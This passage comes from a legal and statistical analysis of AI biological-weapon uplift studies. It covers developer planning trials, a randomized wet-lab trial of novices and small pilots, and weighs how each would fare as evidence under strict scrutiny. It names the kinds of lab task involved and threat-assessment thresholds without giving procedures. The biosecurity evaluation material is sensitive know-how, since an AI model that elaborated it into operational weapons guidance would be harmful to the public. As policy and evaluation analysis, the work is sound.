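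In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the plans were reliable enough to worry about. In a database of 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to actual use, so the researchers set the threshold for delivering a weapon at 26%. No plot had caused 100 casualties, but four had caused at least 10, so they set the threshold for mass casualties at 4%. The biological plans fell below both thresholds.

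This method produces some odd results. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots had led to actual use, so a radiological plan needed a 7% chance of delivery to pass. The biological plans, at 7%, would have been right at that threshold. The test also covered only plans made with the model, so it measured their quality and not how much the model had improved them.

The study shows that a model can sound expert without producing material uplift. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19% of the biological plans, above the 10% threshold the researchers had set. A state's witness could cite the 19% figure but would have to admit that there was no control group to compare it with.

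Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra four hours. This weakens the chemical result and the part of the radiological result that rests on revised plans. It makes the biological result slightly more convincing, because biology showed no material uplift even with the extra time.

In an appendix, the paper calls the trial randomized, but its account of how people were assigned mentions only an effort to balance their experience with language models. The group sizes also add up to 531, not 527. Neither problem would invalidate the study, but a good cross-examiner would raise both.

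A developer's expert could testify that blind graders found no material biological uplift from this model, under criteria the researchers had set beforehand. The state's lawyer should ask her to define "material", and then whether a sevenfold increase in the chance of delivery could have counted as material. She would have to say that it could not, based on the technical graders' figures.

### When the developer's own trial finds uplift

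Anthropic's trials help the state more. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

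Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025. They classify the statistics as descriptive, with no significance test. A ratio of 2.53 could describe a rise from 10% of the available points to about 25%, or from 35% to almost 90%, which would mean very different things. The state should give the judge each group's scores. It should also give the spread between individuals, because with so few people, one or two unusually good plans could change the ratio a lot.

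When Anthropic released Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections known as AI Safety Level 3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of this as "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require those protections, not because it had concluded that it was. That uncertainty would count against a state that presented the decision as an admission of danger, because under *Brown* the state loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

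The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that people playing the attacker saw substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but that both models made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". The developer can quote this to stress the errors, and the state can quote it to argue that some actors might still have succeeded.

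Later trials recruited trained biologists. In one, biologists with doctorates reportedly averaged 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. If the system card confirms this, it may be the state's best planning result, because it suggests that people a verified-access scheme would exempt also gain a good deal.

The detailed results are less alarming than that comparison. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that participants with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology exercise, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. A plan with four critical failures is better than one with seven, but neither works if any one of those failures would stop the attack. The state would have to argue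 that an attacker could find and fix the remaining mistakes, which the trial did not test.

Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, one more than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but chance and differences between the groups are at least as likely explanations. Either way, an expert should not assume that each new model will help a little more than the last.

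Anthropic has since become more worried. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, treats the company's new model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones. The card calls this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Because that judgment concerns well-resourced attackers using a version without safeguards, it is better evidence of what the model could do than of what the public can get from it.

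A state's expert could testify that in Anthropic's trials, people with unsafeguarded models wrote better plans than people with only the internet. The main weakness in her testimony would be that she could not truthfully say any of those plans would have worked.

### Another model as the baseline

Reflection AI made a different comparison in its own trial, which tested whether Beam, its first open-weight model, would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. Ten people used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. None had studied science or technology at university. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model.

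Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that worked on the Amazon study, built the rubric with help from two outside virus specialists. Its 14 pass-or-fail items covered the stages of the plan and made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got before it broke down. One expert graded the plans, whereas Amazon had used at least four graders per plan.

The rubric left out several important steps so that it would not help an attacker. This was responsible, but it means that even a perfect score would not show that a plan was complete. The client could also adjust the weights on the items. Nothing suggests that Reflection AI did so to get a better result, but the state's lawyer would ask who had chosen the weights and when.

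People with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and people with Beam averaged 0.4, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material biological uplift. The trial supports only part of that conclusion, because nobody worked with the internet alone. Scores could not go below zero, so if the typical person scored zero with a model, the model cannot have raised that person's score. But the trial can't show whether the model helped the person who scored 56. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the rare person who does well may matter more than the typical one, and a trial with ten people in each group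 provides very little evidence about rare high scorers.

Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is more useful to a company defending a single release than to a court reviewing the example statute. If both models give forbidden help, the statute bans both, so showing that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3 doesn't defend either one. The comparison may still help a developer challenge the second causal link, since anyone can already download Kimi K3.

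Reflection AI's expert could testify that novices with Beam did not outscore novices with Kimi K3 on this exercise. If she also testified that Beam provides no uplift, the state's lawyer would ask how people with only the internet had scored.

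## Laboratory trials with novices

A laboratory trial shows whether a procedure worked, for example by whether the cells are alive at the end, while an expert grading an attack plan has to guess. Such trials are the most persuasive uplift evidence a court could see, and also the rarest. Only one published so far is large enough to carry much weight, and its main result was null. Novices with the leading models of mid-2025 did not finish the central tasks more often than novices with only the internet.

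### How Active Site ran the trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with the internet alone. About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and most had very little experience of biology.

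Participants worked on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, using cells to produce a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers treated growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus as the core of that work, and the main outcome they measured was success at all three.

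Participants received goals but no instructions. They had safety training and a well-stocked laboratory, but nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked but were not allowed to study at home. The models ran without safety filters, so filtering cannot explain the weak results.

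The assessment is the trial's best feature. Two coordinators, who had no part in judging the results, collected each sample under a code. The staff who tested the samples received them mixed together and did not know which group they came from. In Amazon's planning study, a grader might have recognized a model's writing style. That could not happen here, because a machine counted how many cells were alive. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort or morale, but a cross-examiner will otherwise find little to attack in how the researchers measured success.

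### What the two groups achieved

Active Site published the success rates for the individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues give the combined result for the three core tasks.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
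| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which nine people achieved, five with the internet alone and four with models. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups practically equal. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

Models came closest to making a clear difference on the task of growing cells. Among everyone who entered the trial, the gap in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. The state will prefer the second comparison, reasonably arguing that a determined attacker would not skip sessions, while the developer will prefer the first because it preserves the random assignment. Each group had 64 regular attendees, so models probably did not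 affect who stayed. Still, the researchers compared several tasks in two ways, and one significant result among several is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

Model users also needed fewer attempts to grow cells and succeeded about six days sooner. But more than half of the people without models also succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for novices because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. A developer would argue that most people can already learn to do it from the internet, which the example statute does not restrict.

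The gap in producing the virus, 18% of the model group against 12% of the internet group, is only partly independent evidence, because much of it seems to come from earlier success with the cells. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, and more model users did so. Among those who qualified, roughly 26% of the model group and 22% of the internet group produced the virus. Participants also chose which tasks to spend time on, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly isolate the models' effect on any single task.

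The state's most quotable figure comes from a finer measure. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, and the only exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (A witness should take this figure from the paper, because Active Site's summary for general readers gives it as 16 of 17.)

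The 21 leads out of 22 are not independent of one another. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so a group in which more people start will tend to lead at the later steps too. The researchers call this kind of analysis exploratory, but it does suggest that models helped novices begin the work and get further into it. Hong and colleagues add that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial ended after eight weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have. A state that relied on this point would be asking a judge to accept a prediction about people who had so far failed.

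### Why the help did not carry through

Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Their instructions for assembling DNA were much worse, because they often made mistakes in the required analysis of genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

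Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have noticed the errors, but most of these participants could not. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, told the newspaper that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

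Model users typed an average of 23 prompts a day and turned to models more than to any single website. Yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any individual model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a video of someone's hands conveys sterile technique better than text.

A developer challenging a law that restricts chatbots could point out that it leaves YouTube alone, even though novices found YouTube the most useful resource for making a virus. California lost in *Brown* partly because its law restricted video games but not cartoons. The state could correctly answer that both groups had YouTube, so the trial measured what the models added to it. But that answer helps the state only if the models added something, and they added nothing measurable on the main outcome.

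Heavier users of the models were also not significantly more likely to succeed with the cells, though use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens. The researchers checked this only for the cell task. A developer's expert could cite the lack of a dose-response relationship, but only as weak evidence, because participants were not assigned to heavy or light use. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for advice, so failure may have caused heavy use. The questionnaires about violent games in *Brown* had the same weakness.

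Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the work itself probably doesn't explain why the model users became less positive about the models. A judge who hears a witness speculate about what a chatbot could have done for somebody should consider that, in this trial, belief in the models' usefulness grew among participants who didn't have them.

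### What the participants' transcripts showed

When the trial came out, some readers concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. If that is the main barrier, no chatbot can do much about it, and the example statute addresses a problem that hardly exists. Other readers thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to find out why LLMs hadn't uplifted the novices. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) focuses on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill.

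In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group had requested materials, and 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that most had known what to do but failed at the bench. But many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench was 41%.

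This correction weakens the claim that novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill. If, hypothetically, all 60 people had chosen correctly and the same 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, compared with 14 in the internet group. That would have been a substantial effect on one of the three core tasks.

That supposition is generous, however, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed for some different reason. These counts also cover only the model group. To show that the models' bad advice held people back, one would want to know how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes.

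Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. In May, Torres made a similar observation about newer models. SecureBio has an interest in this claim, as a developer would point out, because its own benchmark had suggested that models were very capable, while the trial had seemed to show that this mattered little to novices. That interest should not count for much, since anyone can test the claim by asking a newer model the same questions.

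The more serious limitation is that better advice does not show that a novice would succeed with it, and nobody in the trial used a 2026 model. If a developer argues that the trial proves today's models harmless, the state can use the transcript analysis to show why the result may be out of date. The analysis is much less useful for meeting the state's own burden, because *Brown* requires proof and the analysis only predicts uplift.

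Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later that year. As of mid-November, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that tested 2026 models. A good trial could settle the question and change the case, so a lawyer on either side has reason to check again before a hearing.

### The small pilots

Two other groups have put novices in a laboratory with a model, on a much smaller scale.

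Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make ordinary bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT's o1 model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five with the model completed the three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the model's favor about a quarter of the time.

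The result after a second attempt is less clear. By then, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five people in the control group had also succeeded, but it also says that one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. The discrepancy changes the control group's success rate by 20 percentage points, and a state that cited the study would have to ask the researchers which figure is right.

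Experts also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck. This made sense in a pilot meant to discover where people have trouble, but it weakens the comparison, because participants without the model could get advice from a professional biologist instead. The researchers concluded that their task had been too easy, since most people without the model could do much of it. Active Site had the opposite problem, since almost nobody finished its core tasks. A trial is most useful to a court when the task is hard enough that people with only the internet often fail, but not so hard that everybody does.

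Some of the Los Alamos team's observations are more useful than the numbers. While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided such mistakes, but people complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

Anthropic ran its own laboratory pilot in 2025. Hong and colleagues cite it and the Los Alamos study as earlier laboratory work, which they describe as rare and limited to ten or fewer people, short tasks, or both. Neither pilot could support a finding of causation under strict scrutiny. A state might still use them to explain how a model helps or misleads a beginner, as long as it did not present them as independent confirmation of uplift.

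### What the main trial left out

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, kept the tasks separate, and simplified some of them, especially the DNA work. They warn that their results do not show that a participant could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project of this kind alone.

Active Site says that the virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza and that it cannot reproduce without help, which is why novices could safely work with it. Hindustan Times notes that no publicly disclosed experiment has shown whether AI can help people make viruses or bacteria that cause disease. No study has tested whether a model could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. Some of these gaps may be permanent, because making the components of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

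Each side can use these omissions. A developer would argue that even the nine people who finished all three core tasks were still far from having a weapon. The state would argue that a model might also help with the steps the trial left out, such as finding suppliers or planning the work from start to finish. That is possible, but this trial provides no evidence of it because nobody measured it.

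Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Newer models, including ones built for biology, make fewer errors. People will get better at using chatbots, and other companies will build tools on them that beginners can follow more easily.

The state should quote this warning that the trial may have underestimated the danger, but a developer can answer it with the METR post by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial. He thinks the trial suggests that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The developer can also argue that the warning isn't evidence that the trial actually underestimated the danger.

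Righetti told Hindustan Times that the fact that any novices made a virus should not be dismissed. He is right about biosecurity in general, since the result means determined beginners are more capable than many people assumed. But it is almost useless as evidence against AI models, because five of the nine who completed the core tasks had no access to one.

### Were novices the right people to test?

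Critics of the trial argue that it tested the wrong people. They expect models to help trained people first, because novices ask vague questions and cannot recognize bad answers. If governments wait for a trial in which beginners succeed, these critics say, people with some expertise will already have been dangerous for several years. History gives this argument some support. People with graduate degrees ran the biological program of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and federal investigators concluded that an Army biodefense scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum's biological attacks still failed, so a good adviser may be most helpful to trained people with gaps in their knowledge.

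Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit.

The usual argument for focusing on novices is that they vastly outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if given the chance. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. If models raised the novices' chance of success by one percentage point, they would add three expected successes, while raising the experts' chance by 20 points would add 0.04.

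The inputs to this calculation are guesses. The calculation also assumes that models give novices any help at all with a real weapon, and that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups. The cases of Aum and the anthrax letters give some reason to doubt the second assumption. If both are even roughly right, an effect on novices far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could matter more than a large effect on experts. The null result is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, though it is not proof of harm.

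Starting with novices is also practical because beginners are much alike. A new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, but the difference between them could easily hide the effect of using a model. Researchers could address this by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, and having half the experts start with the model. Each person would then serve as their own comparison, though what they learned from the first task might help them with the second.

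Half of the trial's participants were studying biological sciences, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience of biology changed how much models helped people grow cells. But all the participants were at or near beginner level, so this is weak evidence about how much models would help a working scientist.

A state defending the example statute should decide whether to argue that models turn amateurs into weapon-makers or that they make trained people more dangerous. If it makes the first argument, it will have to explain why the only sizable laboratory trial of amateurs does not undermine it. The best evidence for the second is the planning trials, in which biologists using Anthropic's models wrote better protocols than biologists using only the internet.

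Those protocols contained critical errors. According to Hindustan Times, when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator found that Claude Mythos had recommended steps "which would actually guarantee failure". A trained biologist might catch such a mistake in an afternoon in the laboratory or lose months to it. Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with trained biologists that would show which is more common.

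## Reading small samples, null results and mixed results

A null result can mean that a model makes no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference. People who summarize trials often forget the second possibility. In January 2024, RAND published a planning study of 15 teams and concluded that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the results, because RAND had only compared written plans. The conclusion also overstates them because a comparison of 15 teams can easily miss a sizable effect.

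The teams also differed a great deal. Partway through the study, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a plan's quality probably depended more on who was on the team than on whether the team had a model. When teams vary that much, researchers need many of them to measure the model's effect.

### Four successes against five

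In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At face value, people with models were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the interval is so wide that this figure deserves little weight. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

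The same result is a drop of 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The state will say that the trial doesn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase, the developer will say that it makes a gain of more than 7 points unlikely, and both will be right. The researchers had planned the trial around a gain from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is 21.6 points, or slightly more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence against a gain of 21.6 points, but it can't exclude a doubling, because doubling a very low success rate adds only a few points. A judge should therefore ask for both the relative and the percentage-point figures.

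The p-value for this comparison was 0.759. That does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models make no difference, though even economists have misread p-values this way.

Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) explains the mistake with a bag of 100 coins. One coin has tails on both sides, and each of the other 99 lands tails 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it twice and gets two tails. The chance that it is the trick coin is about 10%, because only one of the 100 coins is a trick coin. An ordinary coin would land tails twice 9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.09, and the mistake is to conclude from this that the chance of having drawn the trick coin is 91%. In the same way, nobody can turn a p-value into the probability that a model helps people without first deciding how likely that was before the trial.

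### How many people the trial needed

Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% statistical power, a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected if it existed. They assumed that 58.5% of people with only the internet would assemble the DNA correctly and that 42% would produce the virus, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%. In a companion survey, subject experts and practiced forecasters came closer but were still much too optimistic, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish all three core tasks.

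The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times out of three.

The 36% estimate is probably too high. Because successes were so rare, the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the usual formulas for large samples. A direct calculation with that test puts the power closer to 25%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Even ten successes, twice the internet group's total, would have been a null result.

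An opposing expert may object to calculating power after a trial. The objection is sound when the calculation uses the effect the trial observed, because the result only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues more usefully calculated which larger effects the trial could have detected at the observed baseline. Their calculation is weaker because that baseline rests on five people.

A standard approximation gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

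n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate with the internet alone and p₂ is the rate with models. At the 5% level, zα is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. For 80% power, zβ is 0.84.

Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group with a one-sided test (6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436) and about 320 with a two-sided test. Here 0.176 is the value of the expression in square brackets, and 0.00436 is the squared difference. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial that cost $1.9 million with 153 people would cost $6 million to $8 million at these sizes. Fisher's exact test would add roughly 30 people to each group.

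Choosing an easier task would be cheaper, because the number of people needed to detect a doubling falls quickly as the baseline rises:

| Success rate with internet alone | Success rate with models | People per group, one-sided | People per group, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 340 | 430 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 | 320 |
| 10% | 20% | 155 | 195 |
| 20% | 40% | 60 | 80 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 40 |

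An easier task may provide weaker evidence about a weapon, though. A state commissioning a trial should run a pilot large enough to estimate the baseline, then decide whether to pay for more participants or accept an easier task.

### Everyone who enrolled, or only those who stayed

The trial's strongest positive result was for growing cells, but its statistical significance depends on which participants the analysis includes. The p-value was 0.059 for everyone who enrolled and 0.025 for the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

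The success rates imply that 53 people with models and 42 without them grew the cells, a difference of 11. Among regular attendees the numbers were 51 and 40, also a difference of 11. Excluding the other 25 people removed two successes from each group and 21 failures, which made the result significant without changing the difference in successes.

A court should generally give more weight to the analysis of everyone enrolled than to the analysis of regular attendees, because the model could influence who keeps attending. If models encouraged struggling participants to stay, the regular attendees in the model group would include more weak performers, and comparing only regular attendees would understate the benefit. If models led struggling participants to give up, that comparison would overstate the benefit. Equal numbers stayed in each group in this trial, but the kinds of people who stayed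 may still have differed.

Both p-values also come from one-sided tests. The researchers registered that choice in advance, and it suits a trial designed to look for uplift. A two-sided test would roughly double the figures, to about 0.05 for the regular attendees and more than 0.1 for all participants. An expert who called the cell result "significant" without mentioning this would be open to challenge on cross-examination.

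Random assignment can also leave small groups somewhat unequal by chance. Twelve people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet group. The researchers' overall test of education found no significant imbalance, and previous biology experience did not predict success with the cells. The difference therefore probably matters little, but a developer would still raise it.

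### Testing many outcomes at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. A researcher who runs 20 such tests on a useless product should expect about one "significant" result.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues report 31 tests comparing the two groups on success, intermediate milestones and speed. Four have p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce on average. Three of the four concern growing cells, so they are mostly the same finding measured in different ways. The fourth concerns how quickly people learned to measure liquids.

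The researchers did not adjust for the number of individual tasks they tested, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that an adjustment would be too conservative. That position is reasonable for scientists exploring where models help, but a state that has to prove causation would find it harder to defend, because its lawyers would have chosen the cell result after seeing all the others. If the researchers had divided the 5% threshold among the four tasks they named as secondary outcomes, the cell result would have needed a p-value below 0.0125, and neither version of the result has one. The finding is still probably real, since people with models succeeded more often, sooner and with fewer attempts. But that is a scientific judgment about the evidence as a whole, and no single test in the trial establishes it.

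The best-known dispute about such adjustments concerns the GPT-4 trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes five measures, such as accuracy and completeness, on five tasks, for experts and students separately, which makes 50 comparisons. With 50 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001, and none qualified. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

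Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction for multiple comparisons guards against a researcher trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting whichever one gives a significant result. OpenAI began with an obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and Marcus said that this called for a single test. He said the correction had, probably inadvertently, hidden a result that the public should have worried about. He also complained that OpenAI had not reported its p-values.

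Marcus was right about the main question, because correcting for 50 comparisons makes a small trial much less likely to detect a real effect. OpenAI acknowledged that a sample of 100 could reveal "only very large effect sizes". But OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, so a developer could answer that critics picked the one analysis that gives a positive result. The footnote also doesn't give the p-value or make clear whether it refers to the experts, the students or both.

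Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and he compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the model group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with the model, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. Marcus also selected this gap from ten such comparisons, and the correction he criticized is meant to account for that kind of selection.

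An expert for the state could honestly testify that people with GPT-4 scored higher, that the overall accuracy gain was significant without a correction for multiple comparisons, according to a footnote in OpenAI's report, and that the analysis needs repeating. Marcus similarly recommended a larger study of experts with one preregistered test.

### An estimate pooled after the fact

Few people finished each laboratory task, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a rough assumption about the likely size of an effect and revises it using the data. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so a strong result on one task raises the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

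The method estimates that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability of improvement.

The state's lawyers will like these figures because, unlike a p-value, they estimate how likely it is that the AI models help. But the 85.5% probability would not settle the matter even if the state only had to show that uplift was more likely than not. It covers any improvement at all, including one too small to matter. It also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, which the researchers fitted after the trial. They tried four versions and got broadly similar pooled estimates, which counts in their favor, but all four used data from the same 153 people.

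The pooled estimate of a 32% improvement on the core tasks deserves particular caution. Slightly fewer people with models than without them completed those tasks. The estimated improvement comes from successes on separate tasks, especially growing cells, and from assuming that the tasks are similar. Participants also had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so pooling may count some of the models' advantage in growing cells twice.

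Pooling is more useful for estimating how large the effect could plausibly be. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift on a task is probably modest and likely below 2.6-fold. A developer can use this upper limit if its expert explains that it applies to beginners using mid-2025 models.

Summaries of the trial have mixed up these numbers. Active Site tells general readers that uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4, but that is the pooled range for the core tasks, which is much narrower than the interval for the main outcome. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in progress from step to step, though it refers to success on whole tasks. The intervals for the main outcome and for a typical task also happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62. A lawyer should check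 which analysis a number comes from before citing it in a brief.

### *Matrixx* and the 5% line

A state with suggestive but nonsignificant results will probably cite *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, an over-the-counter cold remedy. Investors sued the company for failing to disclose reports from doctors that some users had lost their sense of smell. According to the complaint, the company knew of at least 12 cases. Matrixx argued that the investors had no claim unless the reports were numerous enough to be statistically significant.

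The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that medical experts can have a reliable basis for inferring a causal link without statistically significant data. She noted that such data "are not always available" and that a randomized trial may be unethical. vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality* reports that the Court considered statistical significance relevant but "not dispositive in every case".

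*Matrixx* should stop a developer from arguing that a p-value of 0.059 is no evidence while 0.049 would be proof. A judge can look at the size of the effect, the width of the confidence interval and whether other evidence points the same way. But *Matrixx* is much less helpful to the state in proving causation.

One reason is that the Court was deciding what a reasonable investor would want to know. An investor might sell shares because regulators could act or customers could sue, even if Zicam turned out to be harmless. The case was also at an early stage, so the investors only had to allege facts that would support a claim, not yet prove them. Sotomayor said the Court was not attempting to define "what constitutes reliable evidence of causation". *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues that her remarks on causation were dicta, comments the Court did not need for its decision, and that judges should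 read them narrowly.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. Wrongly letting investors sue over a missing warning may lead companies to disclose more than they need to, whereas wrongly upholding the example statute denies people access to protected speech. It therefore makes sense that *Brown* requires stronger evidence for the statute.

Ethics is also a weaker excuse for missing data here, because Active Site has already run a randomized trial with harmless tasks. A state that relied on a small trial would have to explain why it had not paid for a larger one.

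*The Mattrix* (2011), a commentary on the decision, criticizes the Court for blurring the difference between statistical significance and study design. A significant result suggests that something other than chance produced it, and a well-designed study helps identify the cause. The reports about Zicam had no comparison group, so even many of them could not have shown that the product was responsible. The laboratory trial, by contrast, used random assignment, which would let researchers attribute a clear difference to the models, but it found no clear difference on the main outcome.

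### What a null result does to each side's case

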